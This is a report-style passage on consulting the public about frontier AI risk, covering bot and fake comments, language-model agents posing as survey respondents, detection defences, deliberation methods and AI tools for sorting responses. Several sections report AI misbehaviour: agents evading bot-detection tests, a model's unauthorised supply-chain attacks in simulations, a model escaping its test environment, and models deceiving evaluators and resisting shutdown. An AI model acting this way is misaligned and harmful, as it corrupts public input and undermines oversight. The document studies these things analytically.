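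The bots seem to have been crude. All but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and none contained free text. A simple script that ticks boxes could have produced them. The study does not identify the technology behind the bots, and nothing shows that anyone used a language model, although *The Guardian* called them AI bots.

The UK government said that the data in the flagged responses did not fit the path a person takes through the form. Many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses. This pattern makes the explanation plausible, but the department refused to give Maani and Gilmore the technical records behind its judgments, so they could not verify the flagging. The department discarded more than three responses for every one it kept, and outsiders have to trust that it discarded the right ones. An independent auditor could have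 examined the records in confidence.

Nobody has established who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and say it is consistent with past efforts by the tobacco industry, but they found no evidence of who was behind it. The department had asked every respondent about links to the tobacco industry, but not directly about links to the vaping industry. In a consultation on frontier AI, a similar question about funding from AI companies would help officials interpret genuine responses, though a bot could answer it falsely.

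### Fake comments under real names

American regulators faced a larger flood of comments in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission planned to repeal "net neutrality" rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports the New York Attorney General's finding that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million of them, and a single student sent 7.7 million.

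The industry campaign hired marketing firms to collect comments, but the firms made them up, in some cases using the names of real people. Internal documents quoted by Fortune (2021) show that the campaign wanted to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Investigators did not find that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. This happened years before chatbots could write convincing comments.

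A newer case in California involved software that uses AI to help people write to officials. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) states that the platform CiviClick generated more than 20,000 comments against proposed clean air standards before a vote in June 2025. Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the standards. According to Planning Magazine, the air quality agency contacted about 175 of the apparent senders. Five answered, and three of them said they had not written.

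Three denials show that something went wrong, but not how often it happened. Only 3 percent of the people contacted replied, and people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply. The agency told Government Technology that it had too few replies to reach a definite conclusion. It also did not establish that AI had written the comments.

### Language models that answer surveys

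Language models can write free text and answer a whole questionnaire consistently, which removes one of the signs that gave away the vaping bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI system that took surveys while posing as a person with a given age, education and income. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question asked humans to type one number and AI systems another, it gave the human answer every time. It also adjusted its mistakes to the education level it was given, naming 96 percent of state capitals correctly as a postgraduate but 30 percent as someone who had not finished high school.

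Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few would have been enough because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people that splits 60 to 40, 300 fake responses would be needed just to produce a tie.

Westwood showed what an AI system can do with a single survey, but did not show how many AI systems are taking part in real ones. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that a fake panel member would also need a believable account history and would have to evade checks that compare behaviour across many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. The distinction they draw is sound, although they have a reason to defend online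 panels, since one of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave tests for detecting AI agents to 211 people they had met in person, several AI agents, and respondents on seven survey platforms. Only 2.4 percent of the people they had met failed any of the five best tests. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent at Prolific to 41 percent at Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The seven platforms did not include YouGov, which recruited participants for Meta's 2023 forum and Anthropic's survey.

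A study funded by Prolific found much less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study's detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The study used respondents with good track records, which may partly explain the lower rates. Both studies found Mechanical Turk to be by far the worst, so the choice of platform matters a lot.

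Real people also use chatbots to answer for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may have been pasting their own notes. A participant who pastes in a chatbot's view on AI risk is a real person, but the answer reveals little about what that person thinks. People who appoint an AI agent to speak for them are a different case, because the organiser can know that an agent is answering.

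Most AI agents in paid surveys are there to earn a few dollars for their owners, according to Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*. A comment page pays nothing, so it does not attract these agents, but it may attract people who want to change a decision and have money to spend. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 that participants earned. That makes the agent unprofitable in a paid survey, but 500 undetected responses would cost about $3,100, a trivial sum for a company trying to stop a law.

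### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it can stop | Cost to privacy | Cost to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on responses from one internet address | Simple scripts running on a few computers | The organiser records addresses | Can block people who share a connection, for example in a library |
| Puzzles that are meant to be easy only for humans | Simple bots | Usually small | Can exclude people with poor sight or hearing |
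| Checks on typing and hidden instructions | Many AI agents | The organiser records how people type | May flag people who dictate or use other aids |
| Confirmation by email or telephone | Some comments sent in other people's names | The organiser holds contact details | Excludes people without an account or telephone |
| Official identity documents | Invented people and repeat responses | Links a name to an opinion | Excludes people without documents and deters those who fear exposure |
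| Single-use codes sent to random addresses | Most uninvited responses | The organiser knows which addresses it invited | Closes the consultation to everyone else |
| Meeting in person | Nearly all automated participation | Participants see each other | Requires travel and free time |

Simple defences against bots are becoming less effective. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* warns that advanced bots can solve the usual puzzles and answer open-ended questions. Harder tests may catch more bots, but they can also exclude real people. Zhang and colleagues discarded some of their tests because more than 16 percent of the people they had met in person failed them. A ministry that used one of those tests on a comment page would lose about one in six genuine respondents, and those excluded would probably not be a random sample.

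Checking identity documents offers stronger protection, but it would deter AI company employees who need to stay anonymous. A separate body could check the documents and tell the ministry only that the writer is a real person who has not responded before. Employees would then have to trust that body to keep the records safe. Even a perfect identity check would not prevent self-selection, because the very worried people in the earlier example were all real.

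In open comment processes, officials could more simply stop counting comments and read them for facts and arguments. Read this way, 90,000 identical comments add no more than one. This approach requires no personal data and turns nobody away. It also removes much of the reason for faking comments in bulk, provided that ministers don't quote the totals afterwards. A fake comment could still contain invented evidence, so staff would need to check any claim they intended to rely on.

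Anyone who wants to measure public opinion needs to choose the participants. An organiser could send codes to random addresses, then hold the discussion on video or in person, where impersonation is harder than on a form. Druckman and colleagues think the threat from AI respondents is much smaller when researchers approach people they have already identified, and almost absent in face-to-face interviews. A company that wants advice on delaying a model would therefore need to write to several thousand households to fill a few hundred places, and publish how many refused.

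## Can non-experts judge catastrophic AI risks?

Even if a company selects its few hundred participants fairly, it is asking them about a subject on which specialists disagree. Whether they can answer usefully depends on the question. Someone who cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent may still have a sound view on how much danger their family should accept in exchange for better medicines.

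### What makes the subject hard

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rest on theory, laboratory tests and smaller incidents, because there is no record of AI catastrophes like the crash record a council can check before lowering a speed limit.

Experts interpret that evidence very differently. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large figures.

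Some of the best evidence is secret. For example, if a model produces working instructions for a weapon during a test, publishing them would help attackers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* warns that showing assembly members the technical details of an incident could create such "information hazards".

The facts also change quickly. On 28 September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. An assembly briefed in July would have relied on older results.

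Finally, people may put off thinking about a danger that seems remote. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) calls this "existential fatigue". In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 American voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) interprets this gap as a lack of concern. The gap could also mean that respondents had never thought much about their answer, or saw nothing a politician could do.

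### Facts, values and authority

Suppose a company's tests suggest, but don't prove, that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Deciding whether to release it involves a factual question (what is likely to happen), a value question (how much risk is acceptable, and for whose benefit) and a question of authority (who should decide).

| Question | In the weapon case | What non-experts could add |
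|---|---|---|
| Factual | How much does the model help an attacker beyond what textbooks and other models offer? | Little to the estimate, though they can press experts on how they reached it |
| Value | How large an added chance of an attack is acceptable in return for faster medical research? | A considered preference, with reasons |
| Authority | Should the company, a regulator or an international body decide? | A view on whom to trust and with what checks |

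Some invented numbers show how the factual and value questions interact. Suppose that releasing the model would save 50 lives a year through faster drug research, and that an attack using it would kill 100,000 people. If the release adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, the expected cost is 10 lives a year, fewer than it saves. If it adds 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 100 lives. The costs and benefits are equal when:

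added yearly chance = lives saved per year / deaths in an attack = 50 / 100,000 = 1 in 2,000

Citizens could not work out whether the true chance is above or below that figure, and the experts might not agree on it either. But the citizens could say whether they accept the calculation. Some would want a much lower limit because an attack could cause panic and political collapse as well as deaths. Others might object that the patients who benefit live mostly in rich countries, while an epidemic could kill people anywhere.

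The group could also decide who carries the burden of proof. It could let the company release the model unless critics show that the chance exceeds 1 in 2,000, or make the company wait until it can show that the chance is lower. When experts disagree, that rule could determine whether the model is released.

AI developers now answer many of these value questions themselves. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published frameworks that set out when a model's risks would be unacceptable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that people should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites polling in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation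 and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Those answers are raw opinion, and some of the support for a pause may have come from dislike of data centres.

Austin's objection does not depend on the public being good at forecasting. A virologist can measure a danger better than other people can, but that skill gives the virologist no special right to accept the danger on their behalf. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, take the question of authority further back, to whether democracies should allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence at all. (The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

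Who sets the limits also matters for a practical reason. Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that evaluators engaged by AI companies and using the companies' own thresholds will not reassure a rival government.

The three questions are hard to separate completely. For example, an evaluator who counts a model's answer as "help" only if it saves an attacker a month of work is making a value judgment within a technical test. Still, organisers can use the division to assign tasks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that citizens set values and limits on emergency powers in advance, that specialists diagnose incidents, and that citizens say afterwards whether officials acted legitimately.

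### The 2023 ranking of AI risks for OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked the American public which AI risks developers should measure and reduce. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would join a discussion with participants and respond to the results. The exercise covered risks ranging from false information to AI takeover, so it was partly about frontier AI risk.

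The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP)'s *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an online consultation of 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. CIP told them that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Over two weeks, participants used the website All Our Ideas, which showed them two statements at a time about making AI safe and asked them to choose one. They could also add their own statements. After moderation, the pool held 136 statements, 92 from CIP and 44 from participants.

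The site scored each statement by how often it won and lost. Participants had to choose between two statements, whereas on Polis they can approve of every statement. But 136 statements make 9,180 possible pairs, and participants did not have to explain their choices. The table paraphrases the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring statements.

| What people wanted to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|
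| People fully understand AI and do not rely too heavily on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls to check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and developers are open about how it works | 63 |
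| People do not become too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model just repeats what its user will agree with | 37 |
| Governments regulate AI models like nuclear weapons, because they are dangerous | 35 |
| AI models can speak as freely as people | 33 |
| Governments drop the rules and let AI run wild | 20 |

CIP concluded that people "categorically reject" a "Wild West" approach. The lowest-scoring proposal fits that conclusion, but the proposal to regulate AI like nuclear weapons scored third from the bottom. Participants may have disliked both extremes, or some may have wanted strict rules but rejected the comparison to nuclear weapons.

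Participants wrote all five top statements. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind All Our Ideas, treats this as evidence that the public expanded the experts' agenda. The statement about overreliance supports that claim, because it led CIP to recommend new tests. The statement "AI helps people" is much less useful to a developer.

CIP also sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared their average scores. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, so CIP reported that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. A weakness of this comparison is that governance is a means of preventing the harms it was ranked against. Someone terrified of biological weapons could sensibly vote for a statement about strong oversight over one about weapons.

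Misuse, which included hacking and weapons as well as scams and false information, ranked highest among the risks themselves. "Advanced AI", a category of ten statements on dangers such as AI agents taking over or developing survival instincts, ranked sixth of the 15 categories. Moderators had removed the statement "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because they could not act on it. OpenAI was unlikely to close down in response, but a government could consider a ban, so a consultation for legislators would need to keep such statements.

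Six participants later joined a roundtable with OpenAI. One worried that AI would weaken independent thinking, much as satellite navigation had weakened people's memory for routes. Another feared that governments would come to rely on AI because it made better decisions, and that people would "lose control over our life". This is a gradual loss of control, different from a model escaping its developer.

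A third participant learned at the roundtable that chatbots generally do not update themselves directly from conversations with users. The original 1,000 participants had ranked the risks without being briefed on points like this, so their votes were the first impressions of a representative sample. The roundtable came closer to considered input, but CIP had picked its members from volunteers.

In a two-paragraph reply in the report, OpenAI said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the roundtable. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer definition, and pointed to its existing work, including its grants for democratic input. It also said it was committed to research in line with CIP's recommendations, but it did not address them individually, set a deadline or announce any product changes. OpenAI had promised only to consider the results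 and respond, which it did.

### Do varied groups reason better?

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore argues that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of the most able people. She relies partly on a theorem by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In their model, each person has a few ways of improving a solution and stops when none of them works. The most able people often think alike, so they tend to get stuck on the same solutions. In a varied group, someone else can usually find a further improvement.

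For example, AI specialists might design a system for reporting dangerous incidents that includes fines for any employee who caused one. A retired aircraft mechanic in the group could point out that staff hide their mistakes when a report leads to punishment. The specialists would probably see at once that the mechanic was right.

The theorem holds only if, when someone proposes a better solution, the others recognise it as better. The philosopher Jonathan Benson, in *The Epistemic Value of Deliberative Democracy* (2019), objects that the benefit of diversity shrinks as problems grow more complex. Loss of control is a difficult case because nobody can try two safety plans on a future model and see which one fails. A group that cannot recognise the better plan may choose the plan whose supporter is more persuasive.

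Benson's objection applies to experts too, since they also disagree about which plan would work. But experts are more likely to notice a basic technical error, so his argument is a good reason not to let a group of citizens estimate the danger without them.

Expertise matters less for questions of value and authority, which are the focus of Landemore's recent proposals. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes asking people what they want AI to do for them, what nobody should ever allow it to do, and who should govern it. None of these questions requires a forecast, but the answers still depend on facts. Someone might stop supporting a ban on self-improving AI after hearing that the ban would delay a cancer treatment, or insist on it after hearing how little control developers have.

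### Confident speakers

The political scientist Lynn Sanders made a different objection in *Against Deliberation* (1997). She argued that people judge a contribution partly by who makes it and how, so discussion favours those who already have status and speak in a calm, confident style. She cited studies finding that men and people of higher social standing spoke more on American juries and were more likely to lead them. She suggested testimony as an alternative, in which people describe their own experience without having to present it as an argument for everyone.

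Members of an assembly on frontier AI might be especially likely to defer to someone who lacks the relevant expertise. A member who works in software, for example, could sound like an authority on biological weapons, and few others would know enough to disagree.

Defenders of deliberation reply that organisers can design against this. Stanford's platform, for example, limits each speaking turn and prompts quiet people to speak. Some direct evidence also supports them. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn, examined small groups in 21 deliberative polls and found no strong or regular drift towards the opinions of more advantaged members. However, Fishkin invented the method, and the groups had moderators and briefings that a jury lacks. The result shows that good design can prevent domination, but a less careful organiser might not avoid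 it.

It also does not cover the influence of the experts who address the whole room.

### Discussions that asked about catastrophe directly

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counter-arguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

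The audience heard one main speaker and did not talk in groups, so this was not a deliberation. But Kestin and Soares asked people directly, before and after, for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

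| How much people already knew, by their own account | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to their estimates. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates, and their confidence had also grown the most. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counter-arguments, though only two of the ten experts changed their answers.

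Newcomers may have changed their views because they heard good arguments for the first time, or because they knew the least and so were less able to resist a skilled speaker. Without a control group, or a matching event at which a sceptic gave the talk, the figures fit both explanations. Most members of a randomly chosen assembly would be newcomers, so its organisers would need to take the second explanation seriously.

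The audience was also unusually concerned about AI before Soares spoke. Ninety-three percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

The campaign group Project Save the World came closer to deliberation. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes five weekly discussions of AI risk that began in late October 2025. Members who registered promised to study at home before each one. Their recommendations, in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), include a global citizens' assembly chosen by lot, whose members would serve for at most two or three years. The participants had time to learn, but they belonged to a group that campaigns on global dangers, so their conclusions are weak evidence of what other people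 would think.

The British government also sought views before its 2023 AI Safety Summit on frontier AI. Its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* calls this a "truly inclusive public dialogue". The government's partners were bodies such as the Royal Society, the British Standards Institution and the trade association techUK, which are much better at reaching specialists and businesses than at reaching people chosen at random.

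### How a briefing can decide the outcome

When people cannot check a claim themselves, they depend on whoever selects the evidence. For example, a briefing on the 2023 survey of AI researchers could truthfully report that the typical researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, or that the average estimate was 16 percent. Readers given the second figure would probably be more worried, although both figures come from the same answers.

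The order of the material can also matter. The consultancy Engagious tested messages on AI risk to find a narrative that builds support for safety rules. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, then moving to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, then to future catastrophe, and finally to remedies such as a "kill switch". By the time readers reach catastrophe, they have read several reasons to distrust AI companies.

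*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly advises campaigners to stress everyday harms, because anger about these can create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general. That may be effective in a campaign, but it would make the results of a consultation hard to interpret. Participants might support a pause out of concern for jobs, while officials took their answer as a judgment on loss of control.

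Inviting one expert from each side suggests that specialists are evenly split, even if they are not. Allocating speakers in proportion to expert opinion avoids this, but a minority that turns out to be right may get only ten minutes in a weekend. Organisers could give each side equal time to explain its reasons and tell participants separately how many specialists hold each view.

### A fair briefing on loss of control

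A briefing that left participants free to reach different conclusions would need at least the following:

- **A definition with more than one scenario.** A model that copies itself to avoid shutdown is one. A society that gradually hands its decisions to AI is another, and it calls for different remedies.
- **Test results with their conditions.** AISI observed GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations. Participants would need to know what the model had been told to do, how often it broke the rules, and whether the public version had extra safeguards.
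- **The case for worry, written by someone who believes it.** Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, warns that AI with superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years and that nobody can guarantee control over it.
- **The case for doubt, on the same terms.** Kestin put one such argument to Soares, that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting human goals than earlier kinds of AI would have been.
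- **The range of expert estimates.** This should include the date, the exact question and the number of people who answered.
- **What remains secret.** Participants should know which evidence they cannot see, who has seen it, and whether those people work for the company concerned.
- **The options and their costs.** One option should be not to build the model, and another should be to add no new rules.

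The briefing should also separate doubts about the danger from doubts about the remedy. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an institute that campaigns for AI safety rules, summarises both sides of the debate before giving its poll results. Supporters of regulation say that models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests. Opponents say that premature rules would sacrifice economic gains and give ground to China. A person could accept both claims and would then have to weigh the danger from AI against the harm from regulating it too early.

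Fiction might help people imagine something that has never happened. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels that used speculative fiction, among other tools, to discuss an AI system for distributing electricity during shortages. That subject is far from frontier AI risk, but the technique could be useful there. A consultation that used a vivid story about an escaped model would also need a story in which the company delays its model, nothing goes wrong and patients wait longer for a drug, so that participants consider the harm a delay can do.

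Organisers can measure how much their briefing influences the result by giving half of the small groups, chosen at random, a version that opens with the case for worry, and the other half a version that opens with the case for doubt. With 250 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 percentage points, though this threshold would be somewhat higher if members of the same group influence each other. If 65 percent of one half supported a pause after discussion and only 45 percent of the other did, officials would know that the order of the briefing had strongly affected the result.

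## Can AI systems help more people deliberate?

To compare two versions of a briefing, an organiser needs hundreds of participants, moderators for their small groups, and staff to read what the participants said. Language models could do some of this work, and governments and researchers have tried them in four roles.

| Role | What the model does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting responses | Groups written comments by theme | Write the comments and check the themes |
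| Moderating talk | Prompts speakers, suggests wording or answers questions | Talk to each other |
| Drafting common statements | Writes a text that a group might accept | Write opinions, criticise the draft and vote |
| Speaking for people | Argues in a discussion on someone's behalf | Answer some questions beforehand |

Most of the tests were about subjects far from frontier AI risk, such as disability benefits and the voting age. A Canadian consultation on AI strategy and a Google DeepMind experiment on AI safety budgets were closer to it.

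### How British officials tested their sorting tools

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, developed a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult proposes a list of themes based on all the answers to a question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

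The government-built AI tool Consult saves a large amount of staff time. On a review of the water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and people spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to Think Digital Partners' *government built ai consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025).

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test of accuracy on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. The team measured agreement with a score called F1:

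F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. If a reviewer thinks a response is about safety tests and jobs, and the tool finds only safety tests, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

The average score was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer but only 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator for AI concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process. However, the comparison favours Consult, because every reviewer started with Consult's answer on the screen and changed it where necessary. For example, if two editors each change 20 sentences of the same draft, with no overlap, each version differs from the draft in 20 places but from the other version in 40. The draft would look more reliable than either editor, whatever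 its quality.

Reviewers may also have accepted doubtful answers because those answers were already there, an effect known as anchoring. Reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each response.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a similar tool and includes a better test, in which people and the software analysed the same responses independently.

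| What the department measured | People worked separately | People started from the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the people's themes that the tool had found | 75% | 90% |
| Agreement on which themes each response contained (F1) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anchoring may explain only part of the gap between the two columns, because they cover different sets of questions and the department had improved the software for some of those in the right-hand column. The left-hand column is still the fairer guide to what the tool can do alone. On some questions that more than one person had sorted, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other.

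Accuracy also depends on the material. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.76 for Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. When the Incubator for AI tried Consult on responses about disability benefits collected by a campaign website, the F1 was between 0.42 and 0.46, and agreement between two human reviewers was only about 0.48. A later check of the same campaign's responses by single reviewers gave 0.86.

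A model that sorts responses only labels what people have already written, so it does not make any response more considered. It could help indirectly by letting officials handle more responses. A ministry with such a tool has less reason to impose a page limit, so people can include objections to their own view.

### How a rare argument disappears

One organisation among the 332 commenters on open model weights warned NTIA about Evo, the DNA-designing model that was too small to meet the president's definition of a dangerous model. A sorting tool could lose such a warning at several points. It might merge the warning into a broad theme such as "concerns about biological risk", which omits the point about size. It might leave the warning off the list of themes because nobody else raised it, so that no response could be given that label. Or it might include the theme but rank it 40th in a table,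 when the minister reads only the top ten.

People lose rare arguments too. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends reading 100 to 200 responses to draw up a list of themes by hand. The chance of seeing an argument at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

Someone who reads 200 responses at random is almost certain to see an argument that appears in one of every 20 responses, but has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one that appears in one of every 2,000. Software that processes every response is more likely to find these rare arguments, provided that somebody designs it to look for them.

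The Department for Transport's tool runs a separate search for "golden insights", which only a few people mention but which could matter for policy. In live use, the tool had already found 90 percent of the golden insights on the final lists. This figure may be too high, because the people who approved the lists had read only a sample of the responses, and any argument missed by both the tool and the sample wasn't counted. The Incubator for AI's test provides even less evidence about rare arguments, because its comparison of rankings left out themes found in under 5 percent of responses.

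An organiser could test for this loss by adding a few invented responses to a copy of the data, each making an unusual and important argument, and checking whether those arguments reach the final summary.

### Canada's partly AI-written summary

In October 2025 Canada's innovation department, ISED, asked the public 26 questions about a new AI strategy. Most were about skills, investment and adoption, but three covered security, including the emerging risks of AI. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent about 64,600 answers.

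According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers. Staff checked the work at several stages and aimed to have at least 90 percent of responses in the right category, which would still allow about 6,500 errors. Parts of the published summary were also "paraphrased or taken directly" from the models' text.

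The summary describes "strong" calls and "widespread" concerns without saying how many people expressed them. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, criticises this and the lack of detail about the prompts ISED gave the models. Exact percentages would have let readers check words like "widespread", although they would not have measured public opinion, because the respondents were self-selected.

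The part of the summary on the public's answers mentions misuse of AI, misinformation and weak points in critical infrastructure, but not biological weapons or a model escaping human control. Perhaps hardly anyone raised these dangers, or perhaps the models grouped them under broader themes.

Scassa notes with approval in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that ISED published the raw responses, and BetaKit used them for its own count. Publishing the responses is probably the most useful safeguard a government can adopt when it uses AI to sort them, since anyone who suspects that the summary left out an argument can search the responses for it.

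### Moderating and informing a discussion

A model that helps people talk to each other has a better chance of making their views more considered. The Stanford platform already automatically prompts quiet participants. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in which AI suggestions during online chats improved people's impressions of political conversations without changing their views on policy. This is a gain in civility, but it does not show that participants weighed more reasons.

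Models could also answer factual questions during a discussion. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest an "expert on tap" that draws on balanced material vetted in advance. This might help a small group discussing frontier AI catch a false claim about what chatbots can do. Tessler and colleagues warn that a one-to-one assistant that builds rapport with people could also manipulate them.

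Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, tested a system that answers questions about AI bills and links each answer to the relevant passage. The 24 participants used it to explore two bills they knew little about. When asked what they would change, they mostly wanted to know how the bills would work in practice, for example who would enforce them. Those are useful questions for a legislator. But participants rarely opened the cited passages, so a convincing wrong answer could have misled them.

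### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known system for finding common ground is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach agreement through discussion. Participants never talk to each other. Each deals privately with the software, in a process that takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. About five people each write a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons.
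2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's paragraph.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and picks the best drafts.
5. Participants rank these drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
6. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, and participants vote again.

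The method of counting votes can change which draft wins. Suppose five people discuss whether a regulator may block an AI model that fails a weapons test. Draft A says always, draft B says yes but with a quick appeal, and draft C says never. Two people rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, C, A. If only first choices counted, B would come last with one vote. But in head-to-head contests, B beats both A and C by three votes to two. The Habermas Machine would select B because its method chooses a draft that beats every other draft head to head.

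In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. They compared an AI system with human mediators in 75 groups. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a professional.

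Groups also became less divided after using the system. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points, but it did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement converged similarly, which suggests that a good common statement matters more than whether a machine wrote it.

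People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and the system gave their opinions a weight of 29 percent in its first statements and about 36 percent in its revised ones. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The same team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to match the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Agreement increased again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. None of the nine questions was about AI, and participants did not hear from experts. The team also designed the system, so results from an independent team would be stronger evidence.

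### Objections to drafting by machine

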